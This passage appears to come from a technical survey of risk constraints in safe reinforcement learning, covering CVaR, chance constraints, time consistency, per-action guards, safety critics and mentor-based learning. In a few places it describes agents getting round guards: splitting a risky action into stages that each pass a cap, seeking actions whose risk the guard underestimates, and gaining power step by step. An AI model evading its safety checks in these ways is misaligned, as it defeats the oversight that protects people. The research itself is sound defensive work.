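Second, a chance constraint can leave the problem without an optimal policy. Suppose that at most 1% of runs may exceed 5 units of damage. The agent can go left five times in 99% of runs and N times in the other 1%, for an average reward of 4.95 + 0.01N. This is 14.95 for N = 1,000 and grows without limit as N increases. A CVaR limit of 5 prevents this for any tail fraction α below 1. The average damage is never above the CVaR, so the average reward can't exceed 5. It reaches 5 only if the average damage and the CVaR are both 5, which requires every run to have the same damage. The optimal policy is therefore to go left exactly five times in every run.

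This advantage of CVaR disappears if the score has a cap but the reward doesn't. Suppose the judge divides the damage by 10 and caps the score at 1, and the CVaR over the worst 5% of runs may not exceed 0.5. The agent can go right immediately in 97.5% of runs and cause unlimited damage in the other 2.5%. Half of the worst 5% then score 1 and half score 0, so the CVaR is 0.5 and the agent meets the limit, however large its reward. A limit of 0.5 on the average score fails in the same way, because the agent can cause unlimited damage in half of all runs. Only a rule that no run may score above 0.5 still leads to exactly five units of damage.

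### What happens after the score crosses the threshold?

Under a chance constraint, an agent that has crossed the threshold has no further reason to limit the harm. Suppose storms take the plant's score to 0.5 in 0.5% of histories, whatever the agent does. The agent could then keep the score at 0.5 by shutting down for repairs, or raise it to 1 by continuing production.

| Measure | Effect of raising the score from 0.5 to 1 in 0.5% of histories |
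|---|---|
| P(S ≥ 0.5) | No change |
| E[S] | Rises by 0.005 · 0.5 = 0.0025 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | Rises by 0.0025 / 0.05 = 0.05 |

The CVaR figure assumes that these histories are all among the worst 5%, as they must be if at most 1% of histories reach 0.5. With the limits used for the four policies, continuing production would use 5% of the allowance for the average score, 25% of the allowance for CVaR, and none of the allowance under the chance constraint. An agent under the chance constraint will therefore continue if production earns anything.

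Cordiano and colleagues use a flag that can drop to 0 only once. After it drops, nothing the agent does in the rest of the run counts toward the constraint, so the optimal policy from then on is the same as for an agent with no safety requirement.

After an explosion that scores 1, the maximum, more harm can't raise the score, so expectation, chance and CVaR constraints all give the agent no reason to prevent it. If the judge scores a history by its worst single event, they also give the agent no reason to prevent a second spill as bad as the first. If the judge answers only yes or no, the constraints stop restraining the agent after the first catastrophe.

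An agent may also cross the threshold deliberately. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that minimise an expected cost, such as battery use, while completing a task safely with at least a given probability. A failed run can have a lower cost than a successful one, because a robot that stays where it is uses almost no power. In the paper's smallest example, one action has no cost and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The task must succeed with a probability of at least 25%. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability one half, which gives exactly 25%. Always choosing the second action would raise the success rate to 50%, and each successful run would still have a cost of 1.

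They observed the same behaviour in simulations of a robot that had to reach a target in at least 60% of runs. In some runs the robot stopped pursuing the target while still near its starting point. To fix this, they proposed minimising the cost of successful runs only. In a setting with scattered obstacles, 1,000 simulated runs of each policy gave the following average costs.

| Runs | Standard chance constraint | Only successful runs count |
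|---|---|---|
| All | 5.85 | 5.93 |
| Failed | 0.73 | 4.10 |
| Successful | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Failed runs had a higher cost under the new method because the robot failed by accident while trying to reach the target. Successful runs had a lower cost because the robot used the permitted risk to take shorter routes. In the simplest of the four settings, however, the cost of successful runs fell only from 16.38 to 16.23.

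The remedy needs a refinement if failed runs have zero cost and successful ones have a positive cost, because the robot can then lower its cost by turning a high-cost success into a failure. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the method leave out high-cost successes too, but those runs then don't count towards the required 60%.

For an agent that maximises reward, the corresponding rule would count no reward from histories that cross the threshold. In the example with two actions and a 1% tolerance, going left exactly five times then becomes optimal again, because a run with more damage earns nothing. Nothing the agent does after a crossing affects its reward, so the rule removes the incentive to cause more harm but doesn't create an incentive to prevent it.

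### Why can a good plan look wrong midway?

All three constraints apply to the distribution of scores as it stands at the start of the run. Later, the agent knows that some of the possible histories didn't happen, but they still count toward the constraint. As a result, an action that was part of the optimal plan can look like a mistake.

Markov decision processes without constraints satisfy Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from every state the plan reaches. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed that a constraint on expected frequencies can break this principle, and objected to constrained processes for that reason.

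Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce his example. The process must spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half, it enters a part of the system where it earns nothing, spends 20% of its time in bad states and has no choices to make. Otherwise, the agent chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but spends 10% of the time in bad states. Choosing b gives an average of

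0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.15,

which is over the limit, so the only acceptable plan is to choose a. But an agent that actually faces the choice knows that it has avoided the bad branch. Starting from there, b would meet the limit, because 10% is less than 12.5%, and it earns twice as much.

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal if the limit accounts for what the other branch used. That branch contributes 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 to the average, which leaves 0.025 for the branch with the choice. This branch occurs half the time, so the limit at the point of choice is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, and b exceeds it.

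They doubt that this answer would satisfy Haviv, and they give an example in which it leads to absurd results. A person wants to spend no more than 30% of the time broke, on average, and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If the person doesn't win, sensible behaviour leaves 0.1 of the limit unused. If the chance of winning is 1%, the limit after a win becomes

0.3 + 0.1 · 0.99/0.01 = 10.2.

A winner can squander everything and still meet the constraint, because no one can be broke more than 100% of the time. The limit is loose because winning is unlikely, not because a winner has more money. Chong and colleagues relate the problem to a requirement by Alexander Shapiro, a researcher in optimisation under uncertainty, that a decision should not depend on events already known to be impossible.

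Haviv proposed requiring every run to meet the limit with probability one. This rules out squandering the lottery money, but as he acknowledged, no policy can then meet the limit in his example, because half the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest applying constraints only to what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would then apply to the outcomes of a and b but not to the branch without choices, and b would be optimal both in advance and at the point of choice.

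Whether a plan is consistent can therefore depend on how the problem is restated midway. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by defining consistency relative to a family of problems, one for each starting time. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) tracks a "risk-to-go", the risk still available to the agent, and reports that this gives a consistent policy for Haviv's example.

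Whether Haviv's objection succeeds depends on what the limit is for. Suppose 1,000 plants follow the same policy and the regulator cares about their total harm. About 500 of them will be in the bad branch, and if the others switch to b, the total will exceed the limit. It is therefore reasonable for the others to keep to the original plan, because the bad branch did occur elsewhere. But if the limit is a standard for how one agent should act in its actual situation, it is hard to see why a misfortune the agent escaped should restrict what it does.

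CVaR also creates the opposite problem, where a plan exceeds the limit at the start but meets it once more is known. Policies F and G, from the earlier mixing example, each have a CVaR of 0.4, but an even mixture of them has a CVaR of 0.52. Suppose the weather on the first day determines, with equal probability, whether the plant follows F or G. The plan then exceeds a limit of 0.4 before that day but meets it afterwards, whatever the weather. This can't happen with expectation or chance constraints, because the value at the start is the average of the values after the weather is known.

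### Should the agent commit to its plan?

An agent can commit to the plan that was optimal at the start, or the designer can apply the limit again at every point in the run. Ho, Becker and colleagues argue for reapplying the limit when the agent can't observe everything that matters (*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

In an example from Ho and colleagues, a rover explores a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would cause damage costing 10, while tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost may be at most 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8 if the sensor detects rocks and 2 if it doesn't. Under an optimal plan, the rover enters tunnel A either way, because the two readings are equally likely and the average cost is therefore 5.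 Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", since in half of all runs the rover enters tunnel A when the expected cost is already above the limit, although a safer tunnel is available.

Their alternative requires that, after every possible sequence of actions and observations,

expected cost so far + expected future cost ≤ limit.

A low cost in one branch can then no longer make up for a high cost in another. The rule also removes the need for random choices. If the agent chooses randomly between two actions, each must meet the limit on its own, so the agent can take the one with the higher reward. A mixture of policies that occasionally runs a plant until it explodes would break the rule as soon as the draw selected the policy that does this. In the example with two actions, the stationary policy exceeds the limit after its first move left, when one unit of damage has occurred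 and five more are expected, so the rule forces the agent to go left exactly five times.

Ho and colleagues compared the two approaches with a third, in which the agent replans at each step with the remaining allowance. The table gives their results for a simplified version of the cave problem, with a limit of 5, and for a larger set of tunnels, with a limit of 1. A run breaks the repeated limit if its expected cost so far exceeds the whole allowance.

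| Approach | Reward, simple cave | Runs that break the repeated limit | Reward, larger tunnels | Runs that break the repeated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the first plan | 12.00 | 51% | 1.61 | 50% |
| Make a new plan at each step | 6.12 | 0% | 1.22 | 31% |
| Apply the limit at every point | 10.00 | 0% | 1.03 | 0% |

Replanning was the worst choice in the simple cave. The agent's first move made sense only if it would accept a cost of 8 later. When it replanned, it refused that cost and lost the reward that had justified the first move. Applying the limit at every point avoids this because the agent anticipates the later limits when it makes its first move. The committed plan's violation rates should be interpreted cautiously because its constraint applied only at the start. Its average costs were 5.19 and 1.01, close to its limits.

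Counting past damage is an important part of the rule. Suppose an agent in the two-action example replans after each move, and each plan may cause up to five more units of damage. It always plans to go left five times and then stop, but its allowance resets to five after every move, so it never stops. The stationary policy passes the same flawed test at every step, because its expected future damage is 5 for as long as the run continues.

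Applying the limit at every point is much stricter for a judge's scores than for the rover. The rover may never detect whether it hit a rock, so its limit always applies to expected costs. A judge's score depends only on the history, so it is certain once the history is complete. The expected score is then S(h) itself, and an expectation limit of d requires S(h) ≤ d in every history that can occur. Similarly, a chance constraint with any tolerance δ below 1 prohibits ever reaching τ, and a CVaR constraint with any tail fraction α prohibits scores above κ.

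The policy with the unreliable pump has an expected score of 0.019 at the start, under a limit of 0.05. In 10% of histories the pump fails by chance, which raises the expected score to 0.19 and breaks the repeated limit. If pumps can fail like this under every policy that operates the plant, the agent can satisfy the repeated limit only by leaving the plant switched off.

Ding and Feinberg trace a consistent version of CVaR, called nested CVaR, to Ruszczyński and Shapiro. It is calculated backwards through the run, by taking the CVaR of the next step's values at each step. For the pump, the worst 5% of histories after a failure all end in an explosion, so the value there is 1. Failures occur in 10% of histories and fill the worst 5% at the start, so the nested CVaR is also 1, compared with an ordinary CVaR of 0.28. Ding and Feinberg emphasise that a nested CVaR is not a CVaR. It doesn't measure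 the average over the worst 5% of complete histories, and its value can depend on how many steps the designer divides the run into. Raising the tail fraction to 50% after a pump failure, as in the earlier calculation, preserves the ordinary CVaR, but the fraction then depends on branches that didn't occur, which Haviv objected to.

Under the definition by Ho and colleagues, a designer can soften a repeated limit by applying it only for a chosen number of steps, which avoids the final point where the score becomes certain. A designer could also follow Chong and colleagues and exclude harm that the agent can't prevent, for example by limiting how much each choice adds to the lowest expected score still achievable. After a pump failure, the agent could then continue with the safest available response, even if its expected score were above 0.05. But many small additions could add up to a large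 one over a long run.

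## Is it enough to bound the score of each action?

Expectation, chance and CVaR constraints apply to the whole distribution of scores that a policy produces. Many safety systems check one action at a time instead. Before the agent acts, a guard estimates the probability that the action will cause a catastrophe, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a fixed cap. Suppose that each hour of operation at the chemical plant carries a 1% chance of an explosion and the cap is 5%. The guard never blocks anything, yet over 100 hours the probability of an explosion is

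1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If an explosion scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average score is also 0.63, more than twelve times the four-policy example's limit of 0.05.

### How the risks of single steps combine

Write q_t for the probability of a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the agent gets through T steps without a catastrophe with probability

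(1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − q_T).

The steps need not be independent, because each q_t already accounts for the earlier steps. If the risk depends on events during the run, such as a pump failure, q_t differs between histories and the product no longer gives a single number. But if q_t never exceeds c, the agent still gets through T steps with probability at least (1 − c)^T.

The sum q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T is an upper bound on the total probability of catastrophe. It is accurate when the total is small. For 100 steps at 0.05% each, the sum is 5% and the true total is 4.88%. For 100 steps at 1% each, the sum is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

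Researchers often use a sum because the exact requirement is hard to optimise under. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes how Ono and colleagues replaced the probability of ever entering an unsafe state with the expected number of steps spent in one. Limiting this number also limits the probability, but can be much too strict. If 1% of runs enter an unsafe state and each stays there for ten steps, the expected number is 0.1, ten times the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a well-chosen limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving the safe region, but that the two are not equivalent.

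Averaging over steps errs in the other direction. A plant that is in its safe range 99% of the time on average might still leave it once in every 100-hour run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) calls such an average necessary but not sufficient for safety, and shows that adding a suitable margin can preserve safety up to a chosen time horizon.

To keep the total probability of catastrophe at or below δ over T steps, the cap has to be

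c = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T),

which is slightly more than δ/T when δ is small.

| Steps | Total probability at 1% per step | Cap needed for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.0051% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.0000051% |

No fixed cap above 0 works over an unlimited horizon, because (1 − c)^T approaches 0 as T grows. The caps have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Caps of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on add up to 5%, so they keep the total risk below 5% forever. Caps of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3% and so on shrink too slowly, and their sum grows without limit. An agent that always used the full cap would have a total risk of about 13% after a million steps, and that risk would eventually approach 100%.

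A guard can avoid choosing T by adding up the estimated risks of all actions so far and blocking any action that would take the sum above δ. If the estimates are right, the total probability of catastrophe is at most δ, however long the run. The guard only has to store how much of δ remains. In the plant example, though, a δ of 5% is used up after five hours of operation, and the agent may then take only actions with no risk.

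### Caps that look ahead

A guard can also estimate the risk of everything that might follow an action, but it has to assume what the agent will do later. If it assumes that the agent will switch the plant off after the next hour, it estimates a risk of 1% every time and never blocks anything. If it assumes that the agent will keep the plant running for all 100 hours, it estimates a risk of 63% and blocks the first hour.

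In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability of failure, assuming the same cap also restricts the agent's later actions. For the plant, a safety critic with exact estimates and a 5% cap would allow operation only in the last five hours, for a total risk of 4.9%. Starting an hour earlier would raise the total to 5.9%. If the estimates are exact, the first action's estimate covers the whole run, so this kind of cap does limit the risk of whole histories.

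In practice, the critic discounts distant failures, which weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, a constant risk of 1% adds up to a discounted total of only 3.8%, so a 5% cap would never block anything, even in a run that continues until the plant explodes. The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues also assumes that the critic is accurate, that its training covered every state and action that comes up later, and that a safe action always exists. It further assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with at least some minimum probability, which they write with the same symbol as the cap. If the two are equal, the proof does not cover the plant's 1% risk under a 5% cap.

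In one of their simulations, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits with a narrow bridge between them, while random noise disturbed its movements. It took the long way round with a cap of 5% and crossed the bridge with a cap of 20%. A simulated four-legged robot with a safety critic fell in about 5% of cases while it learned to run faster, about a third as often as one without the critic. When a simulated robot hand had to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops but made the agent too cautious, and an unconstrained agent performed better.

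### Learning to avoid catastrophe from a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), an agent tries to maximise the product of its survival probabilities over T rounds. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus its own.

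The agent can generalise to some extent. If the mentor chose an action for one input, taking that action for a similar input is almost as safe as taking the mentor's action there, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the inputs. But this is not enough to prevent catastrophe in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 and it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

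Their proof relies on many tiny risks adding up. It divides the possible inputs into sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and the agent can only guess there. If the slope of the risk is 1, a wrong guess has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe, and half that on average. But after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of having survived. Capping the risk of each action at 0.01% would not block any of these guesses.

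The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, so a learner can identify the right policy after a limited number of mistakes, even if an opponent picks the inputs. The other requires a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker condition on the class, but the inputs must not be too concentrated on a few values. To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far and asks for help at random times. It also asks for help whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor demonstrated the proposed action, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

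Both the regret and the share of rounds with questions then approach 0 as T grows. The distance rule resembles an action cap, but it becomes stricter for longer horizons, as the table of caps shows it must. The regret bound can shrink extremely slowly, however, because it is roughly proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about two million times as many rounds.

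The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so the agent meets it trivially if the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches 0. Plaut and colleagues respond that a dangerous application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also pursue a reward and can never start again. They require the total chance of catastrophe to approach 0, not only the average chance per round. If the risk in each of T rounds is 1/√T, the average approaches 0 as T grows, but the risks add up to √T. With 10,000 rounds, the risk is 1% per round and a catastrophe is practically certain.

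They reserve this strict standard for catastrophes. For reward, only the average shortfall per step has to approach 0, because an agent can make up for a poor day but not for a crash. They prove that an algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in their general sense also meets this standard for reward, while asking questions in a shrinking share of steps. Their second version of the safety objective adds up the risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival, and they interpret the sum as the total irreversible damage. This version suits reading a judge's score as a measure of severity.

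### When nobody knows the probability of harm

An action cap needs an estimate of the risk, and an underestimate lets dangerous actions through. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the guard uses many theories of how the world works. It assigns each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. Each theory predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Because the true theory is unknown, the guard searches for a cautious theory that is still plausible and uses its prediction as an upper bound.

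Suppose there are three theories left.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |

The average prediction is 2.4%, so a guard that used it would allow the action under a 5% cap, but the real risk is 20% if theory 3 is true. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction a of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. The bound is the highest prediction among those kept. With a = 0.05, the guard keeps all three theories and blocks the action, but raising a to 0.2 drops theory 3 and lowers the bound to 1%.

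The main result requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above 0. If a is less than ε times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the bound is at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every action. This holds even if earlier actions influence the data. When the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, it is enough to use a simpler rule that picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. Its bound becomes valid after enough data, but the result doesn't establish how much data that takes.

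These results make the estimate for each action safer but don't limit the number of risky actions. If the guard applies a cap of c for T steps, the total probability of harm is at most ε + 1 − (1 − c)^T. With ε = 5%, c = 0.05% and 100 steps, that is just under 10%. If c is 5% instead, the bound exceeds 100%.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards in a simulated game of up to 25 steps. At each step, the agent chose one of ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion. For comparison, one guard used the true probabilities of harm. Over 10,000 games, it almost eliminated explosions when the cap on each action's risk was low enough, but explosions were frequent with a 10% cap. Since this guard made no estimation errors, the frequent explosions were due to the cap. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

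The cautious guard rejected almost every action when a was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a close to 1, it allowed most actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guard that used the average prediction. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with ε = 5% would require a to be below 0.00005, where the guard is extremely cautious. The paper leaves several problems open, including how to limit this overcaution and the possibility that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the guard underestimates, much as optimising against a judge exploits the judge's errors.

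### An agent that follows precedent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) build caution into the agent itself. Their agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It can also let a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than it would.

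Their central theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. For any event that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity can recognise, the probability that the agent's own action ever makes it happen for the first time approaches 0 as β approaches 1. The designer doesn't have to describe the event. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. No data from before the event can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account and sees nothing to gain from causing the event.

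The bound does not have to be summed over steps, and the event, such as the plant's spills reaching 100 litres, can depend on the whole history. But the required pessimism can be extreme. The theorem bounds the failure probability by (1 − β)/(k · w), where w is the prior probability of the true model and k is the imagined model's prior divided by w. If w and k are both 0.001, a 5% bound requires β to be 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a while, so that the true model becomes more probable. They also acknowledge that the agent cannot be computed in general.

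The theorem doesn't cover accidents, because the history so far and the chosen action have to determine whether the event happens. If an action has a known 1% chance of causing an explosion, the agent will take it when the expected reward is high enough. A designer could define the event as choosing such a risky action, but once the mentor has set a precedent by choosing it a single time, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it every hour.

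An example by Cohen and Hutter shows a further gap, which is that the agent's actions can lead the mentor to cause an event the agent avoids causing itself. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to favour heads, so an observer who suspects a bias eventually becomes 99% certain of it. If the mentor made every choice, this would happen only with small probability. As long as the event is simple enough for the theorem to apply, a very pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that takes the observer past 99%. The mentor will make it instead, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99%. By the same logic, a mentor who would never spill 100 litres alone might spill the last one after the agent has spilled 99.

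### What action caps get right and wrong

The main advantage of an action cap is that a guard can enforce it while the agent runs. The guard needs only the history so far, the proposed action and an estimate of the risk, not the agent's policy, which may change from day to day. A limit on whole histories, by contrast, depends on the probabilities of many histories that will never occur.

An action cap also never lets safety in one branch offset danger in another. In the cave example, it would keep the rover out of the dangerous tunnel after a warning, however safe the other branch was.

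But a cap on each action's immediate risk can block the safest plan available. Suppose a plant has a 1% risk of exploding each hour, and an overhaul would remove that risk for good but has a 6% chance of causing an explosion itself. Over 100 hours, the total risk is 6% with the overhaul and 63% without it. A 5% cap blocks the overhaul but allows the plant to keep running. The agent could get around the cap by dividing the overhaul into ten stages with a risk of about 0.6% each, although the total risk would stay the same. A harmful plan could pass in the same way, so the protection depends on what counts as one action.

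Gradual accumulation is even harder to catch when no single step has a measurable chance of disaster. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a written specification for an AI model's behaviour, which warns that each gain in power or resources may look harmless while together they create the conditions for catastrophe. It therefore asks the model not to gain more capabilities or influence than its current task requires. A judge that reads the whole history could recognise this pattern, but it gives its verdict only at the end, so a guard would have to predict that verdict in time.

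Adding a running total to the cap limits accumulated risk as far as the guard can estimate it, but the guard still blocks the overhaul. If the agent can switch the plant off without risk, blocking both the overhaul and continued operation is reasonable. If a reaction is already under way and nobody can stop it, every option is dangerous and the guard has to choose among them. Srinivasan and colleagues take the action with the lowest estimated probability of failure when none meets their cap. This leads to the overhaul only if the estimates include the hours that follow.

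## How hard is it to find and check a policy under each requirement?

A guard that caps the risk of single actions needs one risk estimate at a time. A limit on whole histories requires the designer to search through policies, each with its own distribution of scores, and show that the chosen policy meets the limit. If the designer has a complete model of a small plant, the search is a routine calculation under all three constraints. It gets harder when the score depends on more of the history, and harder still when the designer has only sample runs.

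### One linear programme with three possible limits

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programmes for finding a policy usually use visit frequencies as their variables. The policy's action probabilities don't suit this format, because the probability of a history is a product of many of them.

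Suppose that the plant has finitely many states, that every run ends whatever the agent does, and that the end state determines the score. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run, and let z(e) be the probability that the run ends in end state e. The programme for an expectation constraint is

maximise Σ y(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

Σ_a y(s, a) = start(s) + Σ y(s′, a′) · p(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

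z(e) = Σ y(s, a) · p(e | s, a) for every end state e,

Σ z(e) · S(e) ≤ d,

with no y below 0. Here r(s, a) is the reward for a step, start(s) is the probability that the run begins in s, and p gives the model's transition probabilities. The first condition makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters it. To turn a solution into a policy, the agent in state s chooses action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the total of y over all actions in s.

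The other two constraints change only the last condition.

| Constraint | Last condition |
|---|---|
| Expectation | Σ z(e) · S(e) ≤ d |
| Chance | total of z(e) over end states with S(e) ≥ τ is at most δ |
| CVaR, for a fixed η | Σ z(e) · (S(e) − η)+ ≤ α(κ − η) |

The CVaR condition is linear only for a fixed η, so the designer solves one programme for each candidate value of η and keeps the best result. The best η for any policy is its VaR, which is always one of the possible scores. No policy can meet the condition when η is above κ, because the right-hand side is then negative, so the designer only has to try the possible scores up to κ.

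In the four-policy example, the possible scores are 0, 0.15, 0.3 and 1, and the CVaR limit is 0.2, so two programmes are left to solve.

| | η = 0 | η = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of (S − η)+ under A | 0.04 | 0.034 |
| Under B | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Under C | 0.015 | 0 |
| Limit, α(κ − η) | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Best mixture | 67% C, 33% D | 7.4% A, 92.6% C |
| Reward | 4.67 | 7.22 |

The second programme gives the mixture already found for the CVaR constraint. A poor choice of η reduces the reward but never results in accepting a policy that violates the constraint, because η + E[(S − η)+]/α is never below the CVaR.

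Křetínský and Meggendorfer use a programme of this kind for payoffs that depend on where a run ends. They replace the hinge with variables for the part of each end state's probability that belongs to the tail, and they solve the programme once for every possible VaR. With a single payoff, this takes polynomial time even if expectation, VaR and CVaR limits all apply to it. A reward and a separate score count as two payoffs, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of payoffs.

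### Several scores at once

A plant might have separate judges for explosions, groundwater leaks and other harms, each with its own CVaR limit. Every limit then needs its own guess for the VaR, and each combination of guesses needs its own programme. If each judge can give 11 different scores, there are up to 1,331 programmes with three judges and almost 7 × 10²⁰ with 20.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that finding a policy that meets all the CVaR limits is NP-hard when the number of scores is part of the input, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of short conditions. A mixture of two acceptable policies can be unacceptable under a CVaR limit, so the limit can force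 an agent to commit to one of two actions. The proof uses each such choice to set one variable to true or false.

Expectation and chance constraints can't force such commitments, since any mixture of policies that meet them also meets them. Each additional limit of either kind adds one condition to the linear programme. This advantage depends on the score being attached to the end of a run. Křetínský and Meggendorfer report that, with several long-run average scores, the only known method for VaR limits takes exponential time, although nobody had proved the problem NP-hard.

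The difficulty of carrying out a policy is separate from the difficulty of finding it. Their results on what a policy may need are as follows.

| Problem | Enough for a best policy |
|---|---|
| One limit on one payoff | A fixed action in each state |
| Several kinds of limit on one payoff, and every run reaches an end state | Fixed action probabilities in each state |
| Several kinds of limit on one long-run average | Random choices and one bit of memory that changes at random |
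| Limits on several long-run averages | Random choices and unlimited memory |

An agent that can make random choices can need far less memory. In one of their examples, a quarter of all runs have to reach the risky part of a system, but each attempt to get there succeeds only with a tiny probability ε. If the agent gives up with probability 3ε after each failed attempt, about a quarter of runs succeed. An agent that can't randomise has to count its attempts, up to about 290,000 when ε is one in a million, although the model has only three states.

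### The cost of tracking a budget

If the score is a running total of step costs, the expectation constraint becomes Σ y(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ d, and the programme keeps its original size. A chance or CVaR constraint depends on the total so far, so the designer has to pair each state with the remaining budget. A plant with 1,000 states and a budget tracked at 100 levels then has about 100,000 pairs. With three such budgets, it has about a billion combinations.

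Coarser budget steps reduce this number but introduce rounding errors. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, round the starting budget down and every cost up, so any policy that passes the rounded test also meets the original chance constraint. Some policies that meet the original constraint fail the rounded test, especially those whose total cost often ends just below the limit.

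The problem is harder still if costs accumulate until the agent reaches a goal, with no fixed end time. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) shows that a policy with the lowest possible CVaR may need memory exponential in the size of the model. The paper's two exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, though a prototype handled several models of moderate size. The agent needs no memory once the accumulated cost passes the VaR, because the run is then certain to be in the tail and the agent can just minimise the expected remaining cost.

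A judge that reads the whole record can enlarge the state space more than tracking any budget does. If each step brings one of ten possible observations, a 30-step run has 10³⁰ possible sequences, and the judge might score each one differently. Nobody can write down a programme of that size, so the designer has to improve a policy through trial runs.

Chow and colleagues do this by repeatedly making three adjustments based on simulated runs. They change the policy's parameters to reduce its expected cost plus a penalty for breaking the constraint. They raise η if more than a fraction α of runs exceed it and lower it if fewer do. They raise the penalty rate while the policy violates the constraint and lower it while the policy satisfies it with a margin. They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, which no small change can improve, but a very different policy may be much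 better. Rare events also slow the learning. If 1% of runs cross the threshold, about 37% of batches of 100 runs contain no crossing, and those batches give no information about what causes a crossing.

### A faulty recursion for CVaR

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a run and finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. It works for CVaR if the designer fixes η and adds the accumulated cost to the state. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar and others, 2015) proposes a recursion that adds the current tail fraction to the state instead. This is appealing because the fraction always lies between 0 and 1, and a single calculation seems to give the best policy for every α.

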